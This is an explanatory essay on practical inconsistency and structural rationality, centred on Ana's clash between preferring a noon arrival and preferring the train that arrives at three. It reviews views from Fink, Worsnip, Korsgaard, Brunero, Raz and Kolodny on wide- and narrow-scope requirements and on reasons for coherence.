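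It is less obvious what it takes for a preference to succeed. Fink thinks that some preferences are conditional intentions. To prefer noon to three in this sense is to intend to arrive at noon and not at three, if one arrives at either time. That intention fails only if one arrives at three. On this reading, Ana's attitudes all succeed only if:

- she does not arrive at three;
- she does not take the express;
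- if she takes the express, she arrives at noon;
- if she takes the local, she arrives at three.

These conditions are compatible, because Ana could stay at home. But suppose she also believes she will take one of the two trains. For that belief to succeed as well, she must take the local, since she doesn't take the express. She then arrives at three, which contradicts the first condition. Fink adds a similar condition for cyclic preferences. He counts them as incoherent in this sense only if the person believes she will get one of the options or prefers getting one to getting none. This seems right for Ana at the station, but too lenient if she has cancelled her trip and still prefers the local, since her preferences fit together no better than before.

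A preference can also be a comparative desire, in which Ana simply wants to arrive at noon more than at three. Fink assumes that such a desire succeeds only if noon has more of some property than three, though he doesn't commit himself to that property being goodness. Suppose it is goodness, and noon is the better time to arrive, but the coastal view, which Ana doesn't care about, makes the local the better train overall. Both her desires then succeed, and so do her beliefs about the timetable. To get a contradiction, we have to add that she *believes* that only the arrival time makes one train better than the other. If that belief is true, the local can't be the better train while arriving at the worse time.

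The verdict on Ana therefore depends heavily on which success conditions we choose. In *Coherence as the Possibility of Joint Success?*, Lee raises a general version of this worry. He argues that existing theories of this kind have implausible consequences under the standard success conditions, and that changing the conditions to avoid these consequences leaves some central cases of incoherence unexplained.

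Fink also requires that the person be able to work out the contradiction, so nobody counts as structurally irrational for missing something beyond her logical abilities. Ana can work it out in a couple of steps. Even if she then feels no pressure to change, she is still incoherent on Fink's account. Unless the timetable is wrong, she will either arrive at the time she likes less or take the train she likes less. This is close to Ahmed's complaint that she is heading for an outcome she would refuse.

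Fink also objects that Worsnip's test fails for states that people lose by becoming aware of them. Someone may intend to fix her car without having any belief about her own intention, and there is nothing wrong with that. Becoming aware of this state gives her the belief, so we can never see whether she could keep the original state in full awareness. This is a problem for a general definition of incoherence. The objection doesn't affect Ana's case, because her combination doesn't include any ignorance of her own mind.

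### Working out what someone prefers

Other philosophers reach a stronger conclusion by asking how we can tell what anyone prefers. Donald Davidson held that we can interpret people only by assuming that their attitudes largely fit together. He compared this with measuring length. If we found that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect that we weren't measuring length. He likewise doubted that anything could clearly show that someone had cyclic preferences at a single time.

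David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what he believes and wants. One of Lewis's constraints was that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis thought the core of decision theory was a systematic version of the platitudes about belief, desire and choice that we already use to understand one another. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, says philosophers became interested in the subject because they wanted to know how people ought to act and what their actions reveal about their minds.

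Worsnip agrees with a limited version of this. When Tim wants a beer and heads for the fridge, we conclude that he believes there is beer in it. We assume only that his attitudes fit together, not that he has good evidence about the fridge or that he ought to be drinking beer, since he may be missing a child support hearing. Similarly, if we know that Ana has read the timetable and see her board the local, we will probably conclude that she prefers to arrive at three or likes something about the local.

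James Dreier, who says in *Rational preference* that he is sympathetic to Hume's view of reason, uses a similar idea to explain why consistency matters. Someone who never favoured the means to an outcome wouldn't count as preferring it. If so, Ana needs no separate desire to be consistent, because some consistency comes with having preferences at all. This should appeal to a follower of Hume, since it doesn't require criticising anyone's tastes.

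The word "never" matters here because Ana can choose noon only by doing something. Even if a friend offers her a direct choice of arrival times, she has to say "noon" or point to it, and she believes that this will get her there at noon. If she never favoured any action she thought would get her there at noon, she wouldn't be disposed to choose noon. The claim is therefore very convincing if preferences are dispositions. It is less convincing if they are judgements, since someone too depressed to pursue any of her aims may still judge one better than another.

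But someone can be inconsistent about trains without being inconsistent about everything. If Ana books flights that land at noon, asks her friends to meet her at noon and sets her alarm accordingly, we have plenty of evidence that she prefers to arrive at noon. We can then recognise her choice of the local train as an exception because the rest of her behaviour makes sense.

J. David Velleman applies the idea of making sense of behaviour to the agent herself. In *The Story of Rational Action* (1993), he argues that consistent preferences make a person's choices intelligible. If her preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, she can explain them by saying how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he says that an agent wants to know at any given time what she is doing, and mostly manages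 this by knowing what she is about to do.

On this view Ana can be inconsistent, but she will find it hard to explain to herself why she is boarding the local. She can't say she is doing it to arrive at three, because she would rather arrive at noon, or for the train itself, because she doesn't care which train she takes. Still, she might understand her action well enough as a habit. If she always takes the local, she can predict that she will take it today and know exactly what she is doing, so she could satisfy Velleman's aim and remain inconsistent.

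### Can anyone break the rule?

Korsgaard objects to theories that make consistency automatic. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that a norm has to be something we can violate. If Ana counted as preferring noon only if she favoured the express, she could not prefer noon without favouring the express, so telling her that she *ought* to favour it would be pointless. Korsgaard discusses people who are too frightened to accept medical treatment they need to survive. To make their attitudes consistent, we would have to say that they would rather die than be treated. It is far more natural to say that they want to live and that fear is stopping them from accepting treatment.

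This is a good objection to Stephen Finlay's view that instrumental irrationality is impossible. Worsnip also thinks that Finlay goes too far. The weaker views leave room for two kinds of violation. Davidson and Lewis can allow local ones, like Ana's with trains, in someone who is otherwise mostly consistent. Worsnip can allow unnoticed ones. In one of his examples, you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her, and you intend to tell her. Today is your last chance, and you know that you would have to phone. But the call would be awkward, so you avoid thinking about your intention and the phone at the same time, and you never form an intention to call, even though you still intend to tell her.

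Pointing to unnoticed violations doesn't fully answer Korsgaard, though. The charge of inconsistency seemed most serious against someone who has all her attitudes in mind, and on the strictest version of Worsnip's view no one can stay in that state for long. Most violators would be people who hadn't noticed their inconsistency, and some of them hardly seem to deserve criticism. In *Coherence as Competence*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) describes Ace, who believes something and also its opposite, but is in no position to know that he has the second belief. However carefully he examines his mind, he finds nothing wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't think he is blatantly irrational.

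Worsnip has a better reply if he points out that something can have a disposition without showing it. A fragile glass may survive a fall if someone has packed it well. Similarly, Ana may be disposed to revise her attitudes but not do so because she is frightened, proud or in a hurry. Worsnip is inclined to say that nobody can knowingly keep the most incoherent combinations, but he counts the weaker claim, that people are disposed to revise them, as a version of his view. On the weaker claim, Ana can see that her attitudes conflict, feel pressure to change them and still board the local, which is the kind of violation Korsgaard wants. The weaker claim also makes it harder to say that the stubborn Ana lacks a preference for noon, since she may be disposed to revise without doing so.

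### Weakness of will and other hard cases

Worsnip regards weakness of will as the hardest case for his account. Someone may admit that she should donate most of what she earns, and add that she won't. She may be sincere and fully aware of what she thinks, and we can easily understand her. Yet many philosophers would call her incoherent.

Worsnip considers two answers: that she doesn't really judge that she ought to give, and that she isn't incoherent. He finds both too extreme and says that incoherence comes in degrees. In his view, the pressure to do what one judges one ought to do is part of making such a judgement, but it is weak enough for other things to block it. Fink replies that if she can sustain her attitudes in full awareness, an inability to sustain them isn't what makes attitudes incoherent. Worsnip's compromise avoids this objection only by relying on the weaker idea of a disposition,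 and he has to explain how strong the disposition must be.

Fink's own account covers the case, but it relies on a questionable assumption about what it takes for a belief to succeed. Take a smoker who believes that he ought to stop and that he will stop only if he intends to, but who has no such intention. Fink assumes that a belief that one ought to do something fully succeeds only if it is true and one does the thing if one ought to. The smoker's beliefs can then both succeed only if he stops, which requires an intention he lacks. This conclusion depends on the second part of the assumption. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out, a belief that one ought to do something can be true even if one never does it, so it is far from obvious that the smoker's attitudes can't all succeed.

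Davidson also accepted that people can knowingly act against their better judgement. He distinguished a judgement about what is best given all the considerations from the unconditional judgement that a person expresses in acting. The smoker can judge that, all things considered, he should stop, without concluding unconditionally that stopping is better. Davidson still thought him irrational for not drawing that conclusion.

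Three versions of Ana illustrate how such cases bear on practical inconsistency. All three know the timetable and agree that they should take the express. The first is weak-willed and boards the local. The second has a compulsion to board whichever train leaves from platform one, which is always the local. The third used to prefer the local and has sincerely disowned that preference, but her hand still goes to the local at the ticket machine.

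| | If preferences are judgements | If preferences are dispositions to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed Ana | Consistent, but she acts against her judgement | Inconsistent, unless something about the local tempts her |
| Compulsive Ana | Consistent | Inconsistent, if boarding still counts as choosing and brings her no relief |
| Ana with the old habit | Consistent, since she has changed her mind | Inconsistent until the habit goes |

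If preferences are dispositions, people can be practically inconsistent and know it. Weakness of will is rarely a pure example, because the person usually wants something from what she does. The same can be true of compulsion. If boarding from platform one relieves Ana's anxiety and she cares about that, the relief is part of the outcome. If the compulsion moves her legs as a sneeze moves her head, she isn't choosing anything. The inconsistent cases lie in between, where she controls what she does but gets nothing she wants from it.

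If preferences are judgements, none of these three is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could knowingly keep the combination, because all three judge that they should choose noon and should choose the express. Only the stubborn Ana, who also judges that she should choose the local, would be a counterexample, and she is much harder to imagine.

Thoma (2021) suggests a third reading, on which preferences track how desirable something is given all the agent's relevant attitudes, rather than being judgements themselves. This would make the stubborn Ana even harder to imagine. If only the arrival time matters to her and she would rather arrive at noon, the express is presumably more desirable given everything she wants and believes. Her insistence on the local would then look like a mistake about her own preferences. The third Ana's habit wouldn't count as a preference either, even if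 it led her to take the local every Monday.

Her friend's offer of a free ticket for the express helps tell these people apart. The Ana with the old habit has good reason to accept it on Sunday, because it would stop her from pressing the wrong button on Monday. If the stubborn Ana accepts it too, we should doubt that she really judges the local to be the train to choose. If she turns it down and still says she would rather arrive at noon, we have to decide whether to believe her.

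## Which attitude should the agent give up?

Suppose Ana does have the whole combination and wants to be rid of it. She could change any of three things:

- her preference for the local over the express;
- her preference for noon over three;
- her belief that the express gets in at noon, or that the local gets in at three.

She could even change her belief by interfering with the railway. If she reported a cow on the line and the express had to wait outside the city until three, she could correctly believe that both trains arrive at three. Taking the local would then be no worse than taking the express. Some ways of removing a conflict are clearly worse than others. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason*, credits Mark Schroeder with pointing out ways like this one, but ignores them because nobody suggests that they are rational.

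### Wide and narrow scope

O stands for Ana's preference for noon over three, and P for her preference for the local over the express. M stands for her beliefs about where the trains lead, together with the fact that she cares about nothing else in them. R[…] means that rationality requires whatever is in the brackets, and ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

| Version | Formula | What it requires of Ana |
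|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | R[¬(O ∧ M ∧ P)] | Not to have all of these attitudes together |
| Intermediate | M → R[¬(O ∧ P)] | Given her beliefs, not to have both preferences |
| Narrow scope | (O ∧ M) → R[¬P] | Given her beliefs and her preference for noon, not to prefer the local |

The versions differ in how much falls inside the brackets, which is why philosophers talk about scope. Under the wide-scope requirement, Ana may give up whichever of the attitudes she likes. Under the narrow-scope requirement, as long as she has the other attitudes, she must stop preferring the local. *Instrumental rationality, symmetry and scope* (Brunero 2012) compares wide, medium and narrow versions of means-end coherence, a similar requirement on intentions.

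Narrow-scope requirements could also point in other directions. (P ∧ M) → R[¬O] would require Ana to stop preferring noon because she prefers the local, and (O ∧ P) → R[¬M] would require her to change her mind about the trains because of what she prefers. If all three narrow requirements held, she would have to give up something in each of O, M and P, although one change would be enough to remove the inconsistency. Defenders of narrow scope therefore have to choose a direction. They usually choose the one from ends to means, and Brunero agrees that reversed versions of the requirement are less plausible.

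None of these formulas requires Ana to *prefer* the express. If she became indifferent between the trains, she would satisfy all of them but still violate Ahmed's stability condition.

### Wicked ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* discusses a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If we accept a narrow-scope requirement and take "requires" to mean that he ought to comply, then he ought to intend the murder. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, because he would have made it true that he ought to kill someone just by setting himself an end. Way gives a less dramatic example of a student who intends to pass a class and believes she must cheat on the exam to do so.

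The ruler's case is one of practical inconsistency only if he cares solely about staying in power rather than going into exile, and yet prefers to spare his rival. Under a narrow-scope requirement, he would then have to give up his one decent preference. But if he had any scruples about murder, the murder would be part of the outcome, and he might have no conflict at all. So the problem arises less often for preferences than for intentions, but it still arises.

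A wide-scope requirement forbids only the whole combination of attitudes, so it doesn't imply that the ruler ought to kill anyone. He can comply by giving up his preference for power. Wide scope also fits more ordinary cases. In an example of Finlay's, a man plans to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds that he could get one only by stealing it. The reasonable thing is to give up on the ring.

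But suppose the ruler can't stop wanting power or change his belief about how to keep it. Then he can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending the murder. If people ought to take whatever means are necessary for doing what they ought to do, he ought to intend the murder after all.

Michael Bratman replies that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. Someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there. Brunero objects that the ruler might not know he can't revise his end. If he deliberated carefully and then decided on the murder, he would seem to be governing himself, and so to have a reason to be coherent after all.

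It is simpler to deny that "rationality requires it" implies "he ought to do it", though whether the implication holds is a separate question. We can admit that the ruler's attitudes would fit together better if he preferred the murder, without recommending that he prefer it. But a defender of narrow scope can say the same, so bootstrapping by itself doesn't decide between the two views. In a related move, Schroeder defends the narrow principle in a *subjective* sense of "ought", which depends on what the agent reasonably believes, whether or not it is true. Way replies that Schroeder must show that the principle is true in this sense and that it helps explain why neglecting the means is irrational.

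### Are all the exits equally good?

Suppose Ana wants to keep preferring the local, so she tells herself the timetable must be out of date. She no longer has the combination, and she satisfies the wide-scope requirement just as well as if she had switched to the express. But she had good evidence for her belief about the trains and dropped it only because it was inconvenient. This is the symmetry objection, which Schroeder, Niko Kolodny and others have raised against wide scope.

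Brunero accepts that some ways of resolving the inconsistency are more rational than others. In his example, someone intends to pass a test and believes that he must intend to study in order to pass, but he doesn't intend to study. Deciding to study seems more rational than giving up on the test, which in turn seems more rational than abandoning the belief that he needs to study.

He denies that this is a problem for wide scope, because means-end coherence is only a local requirement. In some respects it resembles what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, such as the duty to keep promises, which counts towards what one should do without settling it. Someone who steals money to repay a debt as promised has done something wrong, but that doesn't show we have misdescribed the duty to keep promises. Similarly, Ana can satisfy one requirement of rationality by violating another.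 If she thinks the timetable shows conclusively that the express arrives at noon, it is irrational of her not to believe that it does.

Sometimes the agent should change the belief. If Ana hears that engineering works have delayed the express until four, she should drop her belief that it arrives at noon, and she can then prefer the local without conflict. Brunero argues that someone who gives up a means belief need not have violated any requirement of rationality, even a local one. This seems to count against narrow scope, which implies that Ana was required to stop preferring the local while she had the belief, and she never did.

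Errol Lord replies, in defense of narrow scope, that someone can fail to do what a conditional requirement calls for without violating it. If members of a club have to pay a fee in January, someone who resigns in December *exits* from the rule rather than breaking it. Ana likewise exits from the narrow-scope requirement when she learns about the engineering works. On this view she may change any of her attitudes, but only changing her preference between the trains counts as *complying*.

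Lord's distinction makes narrow scope more flexible, but it doesn't explain why Ana should comply when she could exit. Kolodny looks for the answer in how people reason. He separates the question of which combinations of attitudes are irrational from that of how someone should get out of one. He thinks a requirement about how to get out has wide scope only if the person can reason from the content of each conflicting attitude to dropping the other.

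If preferences are judgements, Ana can easily reason from the arrival times to the trains. Noon is the time to choose, the express gets in at noon and the local at three, and nothing else matters, so the express is the train to choose. It would be very odd for her to reason in the other direction, from the judgement that the local is the train to choose, and the fact that it gets in at three, to the conclusion that three is the time to choose. She would first need some grounds for choosing the local, and all she cares about is when it arrives.

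So a preference between the trains has to depend on a preference between the arrival times, whereas Ana can prefer arriving at noon for reasons unrelated to the trains, such as lunch with a friend. This is a good reason for her to change which train she prefers by default, and it doesn't assume that the requirement has narrow scope. Her attitudes are inconsistent because together they violate the wide-scope requirement, and she can usually tell which one to give up from what she cares about in the trains.

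Brunero writes about intentions, so he needs a different explanation of the difference between adopting the means and dropping the end. He draws on Bratman's idea that people have general policies as well as particular intentions. Someone might have a policy of seeing her plans through, yet drop each plan as soon as it becomes tiresome. Her conduct conflicts with her policy even though she always drops the end in time to avoid means-end incoherence. If she has no such policy, Brunero isn't inclined to call her instrumentally irrational, though she may deserve criticism on other grounds. His explanation wouldn't help much with Ana, who can prefer noon without having committed herself to it.

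### From noticing the conflict to removing it

Even if Ana knows which preference to change, she may not be able to change it just by deciding to. She might still prefer the local after concluding that she ought to prefer the express. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, distinguish reasoning *about* attitudes, through which people discover attitudes, from reasoning *in* attitudes, through which they form them. Ana needs to reason in attitudes to change her preference.

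People commonly reason this way with beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, concludes that the match is off. She thinks about the rain and the match, without having to think about her own beliefs. In *Reasoning with preferences* (2006), John Broome asks whether people can reason the same way with preferences.

If preferences are judgements, people can fairly clearly reason with them, as Ana did when she reasoned from arrival times to trains. If preferences are dispositions to choose, it is harder to say. She could perhaps think "rather noon than three, so rather the express than the local", but this thought might not affect which button she presses at the ticket machine. Broome has since revised his account of reasoning considerably, partly in response to criticism from Jonathan Dancy, but he still thinks practical reasoning is much more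 like reasoning with beliefs than Dancy does. Dietrich and Staras build on Broome's later work and count preferences among the attitudes people reason with.

Another difficulty is that this kind of reasoning produces new attitudes but may leave the old ones in place. Ana starts out preferring the local and reasons her way to a preference for the express. Unless something removes the earlier preference, she now has both and is hardly more consistent than before.

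*A Broomean Model of Rationality and Reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Robert Sugden, examines this problem formally. It sorts many requirements of rationality into three types. *Closedness* requirements call for an attitude that follows from others one has. *Consistency* requirements rule out having certain attitudes together, and *completeness* requirements rule out having no attitude on some question. The three authors argue that reasoning can achieve closedness but doesn't in general achieve consistency or completeness.

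The wide-scope requirement on Ana is a consistency requirement, so on this model she can reason correctly and still violate it. In practice, if her preferences are judgements, the new one will probably replace the old one. If they are dispositions, she may need to do something else to change the old one, such as deliberately buying the other ticket for a few weeks.

### Ana and the Tortoise

Giving Ana a further preference for being consistent won't help her if she isn't disposed to act on her preferences. The reason goes back to Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*.

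The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise to connect those three to the conclusion, and then another. The extra premises never make the argument stronger, because the first two already entailed the conclusion. At most, they could draw the Tortoise's attention to something he had missed.

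The same thing can happen with preferences:

1. Ana prefers noon and believes that the express will get her there at noon, but she prefers the local.
2. We persuade her to prefer being consistent to being inconsistent.
3. She believes that switching to the express would make her consistent and that sticking with the local would leave her inconsistent.
4. She still prefers to stick with the local.

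She now has the same problem about consistency that she had about arrival times. We could give her a further preference for acting on her preference for consistency, but she could fail to act on that too.

Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes a rule from James Dreier: if you desire something and believe that an action will bring it about, you ought to perform the action. Dreier argues that a desire to follow this rule wouldn't help someone who isn't motivated by the rule itself, because she would need the rule to get from that desire to an action. Jollimore adds that an agent called Ann doesn't have to acknowledge such a principle, so long as she is motivated to act as it requires.

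Railton's *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997) also connects Carroll's paradox with practical reason. Brunero (2005) rejects both Railton's and Dreier's accounts of the connection. He thinks instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to *combine* willing an end with taking the necessary means. In his view, the threat of a regress shows only that this commitment can't itself be one of the things to be combined, and doesn't support instrumentalism, the view that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality.

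Ana therefore needs the ability to combine her preferences and beliefs, and giving her another preference or belief can't replace it. But the regress is a serious obstacle only if she lacks this ability altogether. Suppose she matches means to ends everywhere except at the ticket office. If someone points out the conflict and she would rather be consistent, she may well switch to the express, because she normally acts on what she wants.

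### When the preference for the outcome should go

By default Ana should change trains, but this assumes that she has correctly described what she cares about. Suppose she has thought it through and is still reluctant, week after week, to buy a ticket for the express. Eventually she realises that she dreads the family lunch at noon. She had told herself that she preferred to arrive at noon because she thought she ought to enjoy such lunches. Her reluctance was a better guide to what she wanted than her stated preference, so she should give up the preference for noon.

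Often the agent only needs to describe the outcome more precisely. The man who won't steal a ring for his wife still wants her to have one, but not a stolen one. Finlay imagines someone who values world peace but believes that only slaughtering half the world's population could bring it about. It would be absurd to require him to stop valuing peace just because he rejects the slaughter.

However, some settled reluctances are just habits or fears and don't reveal a value. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck 2022) discusses an example of Daniel Hausman's that suggests how to tell the difference. A woman who cares about her health sometimes goes on sugar binges, though she knows they are bad for her and regrets them immediately afterwards. Hausman thinks her general concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret all help to show that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully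 rational.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that Hausman's example makes sense only if we assume that the person in it has a rational agent hidden inside her, whose true preferences her psychology distorts. Beck answers that no such inner agent is necessary. The person's corrected preferences are the ones she would have if she satisfied the requirements of structural rationality.

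There may be several ways to satisfy a wide-scope requirement, though. If cake and fruit matter to the woman only for their effect on her health, she could become consistent by switching to fruit or by ceasing to care about her health. Her regret makes switching to fruit much more plausible.

We can look for similar evidence about Ana. If she is annoyed with herself whenever the local train arrives at three, and books all her other journeys to arrive by noon, she should change trains. But if she is relieved each week to have missed lunch, she should admit that she would rather arrive at three.

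## Is there a reason to be consistent as such?

Ana may be able to tell which attitude to change by whether she feels annoyed or relieved when she arrives at three. But this doesn't explain why she should change any of her attitudes just because they conflict. Some philosophers agree that she is irrational but think the conflict itself gives her no reason to do anything.

It is easy to run together three claims about Ana:

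- her attitudes are irrational in combination;
- she ought to change at least one of them because they conflict;
- keeping them will cost her something.

Suppose an eccentric pays Ana £1,000 a week for as long as she has the whole combination of attitudes, whichever train she takes. Her attitudes are as irrational as before, but keeping them makes her richer, and she probably ought to keep them if she can. An attitude that makes someone worse off isn't necessarily irrational either. Someone who has always wanted to be a poet may end up much worse off because of it without any conflict in her attitudes.

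### Raz on means without ends

Raz (2005) argues in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that we have reasons to do worthwhile things and to take the steps that make them possible, but no further reason to make our means fit our ends.

Suppose a friend needs Ana's help with a piano in the city at noon. Ana then has a reason to be there at noon, and so a reason to take the express. Under Raz's *facilitative principle*, anyone with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow one of the plans that would enable her to do it, whatever her own aims are. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, so she has a reason to buy food.

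Merely having an aim creates no such reason, so a would-be murderer has none to buy poison.

Raz accepts that people can go wrong about means whether or not their ends are worthwhile. In his example, a woman has decided to buy a car and knows she must make an offer to get it, but says she never intends to make one. He thinks she is irrational whether or not the car is worth having, because her capacity to respond to what she sees as reasons isn't working properly. If the car is a wreck, she is better off without it only by luck.

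He also doubts that this malfunction has any special connection to means. One teacher believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but doesn't care. Another does care, and thinks good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but can't bring himself to write them. The same weakness of will can explain both the first teacher's failure to adopt an end and the second's failure to take the means to his. Raz uses the word "myth" in his title because he thinks no special kind of rationality governs means and ends.

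One could accept all this and still think that Ana has an extra reason not to have the whole combination. Raz objects that every way of removing the conflict would satisfy this reason, so she would have a reason for each, including switching to the express and no longer wanting to arrive at noon. This seems harmless in Ana's case, but it would also give the murderer a reason to buy the poison, since buying it would remove his inconsistency. Bootstrapping would then return even with wide scope.

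Kiesewetter and Worsnip trace this argument to a broad principle, that a reason for an end is also a reason for anything that would help to achieve it. Some philosophers reject the principle. Killing oneself would end hunger pangs, but it is hard to believe that a hungry person has even a slight reason to do it. Raz denies that he needs the principle, because buying the poison would be a *way* of satisfying the supposed reason, whereas killing oneself is a means to ending hunger. He still has to assume that a reason to avoid a combination is a reason for each way of avoiding it. This is plausible for drinking and driving, since the reason not to combine them does seem to give a motorist some reason not to drink, but it is much less obvious when one way of avoiding the combination involves murder.

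Raz adds that even contradictory beliefs need not give us a reason to change them. When we discover a contradiction, we learn that at least one of our beliefs is false. Raz dismisses this discovery ("Big deal!") because we already knew that some of our beliefs were false. If we can't tell which are false, we may drop a true belief by mistake, and if we drop all the contradictory beliefs, we may lose several true ones.

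Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss an author who believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake. Her beliefs are inconsistent, and arguably she is right to keep them all. But she would have to give up many well-supported claims to be sure of removing the mistake. Ana needs to change only one preference between two trains, and Ana can usually tell that this is the one to change. Raz could answer that Ana's reason to change is then whatever counts against preferring the local, and that the conflict merely drew her attention to it.

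### Kolodny's error theory

Niko Kolodny develops this answer into a general theory. He thinks that when attitudes conflict in this way, at least one of them already lacked adequate support, so we don't need a further rule against the combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who intends to start World War III and believes he will do so only if he intends to launch a nuclear missile, but refuses to form that intention. One of his attitudes ought to change, but only because he should never have intended to start a war.

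The theory needs there to be such a fault in every case. The encyclopedia sets out an argument for this about intentions, which we can adapt to Ana's preferences:

1. If it isn't wrong for Ana to hold her beliefs about the trains, then she ought to hold them.
2. If it isn't wrong for her to prefer noon to three, then she ought to prefer noon.
3. Suppose that neither her beliefs nor her preference for noon is wrong. Then she ought to have all of them.
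4. If someone ought to prefer one outcome to another, ought to believe that one action leads to the first and another action to the second, and has nothing else at stake, then she ought to prefer the action that leads to the first.
5. So Ana ought to prefer the express, and her preference for the local is at fault.
6. Therefore, whatever her situation, at least one of her attitudes is at fault: a belief about the trains, the preference for noon, or the preference for the local.

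The argument becomes an error theory once we add a claim about our own reactions. We can see that something must be wrong with Ana's attitudes before we know what it is, and we mistakenly conclude that she has broken a rule against combining them.

Kolodny also tries to explain why a charge of irrationality seems to have force for the person accused. Ana can tell that she should change something, so she ought to work out what. Once she has a view, calling her irrational only reminds her of what she already thinks she has reason to do. Her view may be wrong, so the reason may be merely apparent. This explanation assumes that people should follow their own judgements about their reasons, and Kolodny accepts that rationality requires this. He is sceptical of other requirements, such as means-end coherence and consistency of belief.

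### When both arrival times are fine

Step 2 leaves no room for optional aims. Suppose Ana's friend is free for lunch at noon and her brother is free for a walk at three, and she has equally good reasons to choose either. If someone offers her the two times, it's fine for her to choose noon, but she doesn't have to. It's also fine for her to take the local, since it gets her there for the walk. None of her attitudes seems to be at fault, but she has the whole combination.

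Similar cases arise for intentions. Someone who ought to take a can of beans may take the one on the left or an equally good one on the right, so the intention to take the left-hand can is neither forbidden nor required. In Kiesewetter and Worsnip's example, your reasons allow you to go to the supermarket but don't require it, and you know you would have to get on your bike to go. Intending to go is fine, and so is not intending to get on your bike. But it seems irrational to intend to go without intending to get on your bike while you believe that the trip depends on it.

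Kolodny's theory can handle the tie between Ana's arrival times if preferences are judgements. When the reasons are equally good, she is mistaken to judge that noon is *the* time to choose, and she should think that either will do. This reply isn't available if preferences are dispositions to choose, because there is no mistake in being disposed to reach for the left-hand can.

Even for judgements, the reply works only if the reasons never leave two opposing answers open. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a similar problem for degrees of belief. Suppose Ana's evidence allows her to think it either 60% or 61% likely that the express will be on time, and so either 40% or 39% likely that it will be late. If she chooses 61% and 40%, each figure is acceptable, but they add up to 101%. Defenders of the theory can deny that evidence ever permits two precise figures. On one view, it permits only an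 imprecise estimate.

Kolodny and Errol Lord suggest instead that adopting an aim changes what one has reason to do. Once you intend to go to the supermarket, getting on the bike is no longer optional. Raz allows something similar for aims that are worth having. The run on August 20th matters far more to someone set on running a marathon every day that month than to someone who just wants to know what a marathon feels like. If Ana has made it her aim to have lunch with her friend, that may be enough to make her preference for the local a mistake. But it is hard to see how a mere preference for arriving at noon could do the same. If it could make her reasons favour the express, her preference for the local could just as easily make them favour arriving at three.

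Benjamin Kiesewetter, who also explains structural irrationality through reasons for particular attitudes, deals with optional aims by appealing to waste. Someone who keeps an intention that she won't carry out is liable to spend time or money on it for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument about whole patterns of intention, which would run as follows if Ana *intended* to arrive at noon without intending to take the express:

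1. She ought to know that she doesn't intend to take the express.
2. So she ought to expect that she won't arrive at noon.
3. Her intention to arrive at noon is then pointless, and it has some cost, since she will keep the time free and check her progress towards it.
4. So she would do better to have neither intention than to have only the intention to arrive at noon.

This doesn't assume that she ought to aim at noon, so it can cover optional aims. One may doubt the first step, since people don't always notice what they have failed to intend. The bigger problem is that Ana has a preference rather than an intention. People sensibly prefer things they know they won't get, such as sunshine in a wet week. Ana can sit on the local and still prefer noon without keeping noon free for anything. An appeal to waste therefore explains conflicts among intentions better than it explains her conflict.

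### Getting out the wrong way

The error theory also has trouble with people who remove a conflict by making things worse. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman intends to kill her boss but hasn't yet decided how. She knows she ought to give up the plan, but instead she decides to poison the office coffee. She now has another intention she ought not to have, and she is still going against her own judgement, so she hasn't improved according to either of Kolodny's explanations. Yet she seems to have put something right, because her intentions now fit together.

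A defender could reply that nobody can have all the attitudes she ought to have while they conflict, so removing the conflict is at least necessary for having them. But necessary conditions are too easy to satisfy. Either posting a letter or burning it is a necessary condition of posting it, so by this reasoning a person who ought to post a letter meets a requirement by burning it. Even staying inconsistent would count as progress, since "either intending the right means or being inconsistent" is a necessary condition of intending the right means.

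Raz can say that the poisoner has improved in that she now functions better as an agent, though it would be better for everyone if she didn't. He has more difficulty explaining why a conflict seems to call for a response. An optician who tells Ana that her eyesight is poor is assessing her eyes, whereas a friend who points out that her preferences conflict seems to be telling her to reconsider them.

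### Why coherence might matter after all

Anyone who thinks Ana has a reason to be consistent has to say what it is. Her conflict involves both beliefs and preferences. A reason for a belief is normally evidence that it is true, whereas a reason for a choice concerns what is valuable or what someone wants, so it is hard to see what single reason could count against a mixture of the two. A consistent mind is a good thing to have, but a reason to have a trait, such as quick reflexes, isn't a reason for everything the trait makes us do, such as flinching at every bang. The value of a consistent mind therefore doesn't give Ana a reason to be consistent in this case.

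Michael Bratman at first located the fault in the habits and processes that produce a person's intentions, and Raz built his own account on that work. Bratman later held that we have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself. This view fits Ana's case fairly well if her preferences are judgements, since she can't be guided by both when she buys a ticket. Unlike an appeal to good habits, it also applies to each separate conflict.

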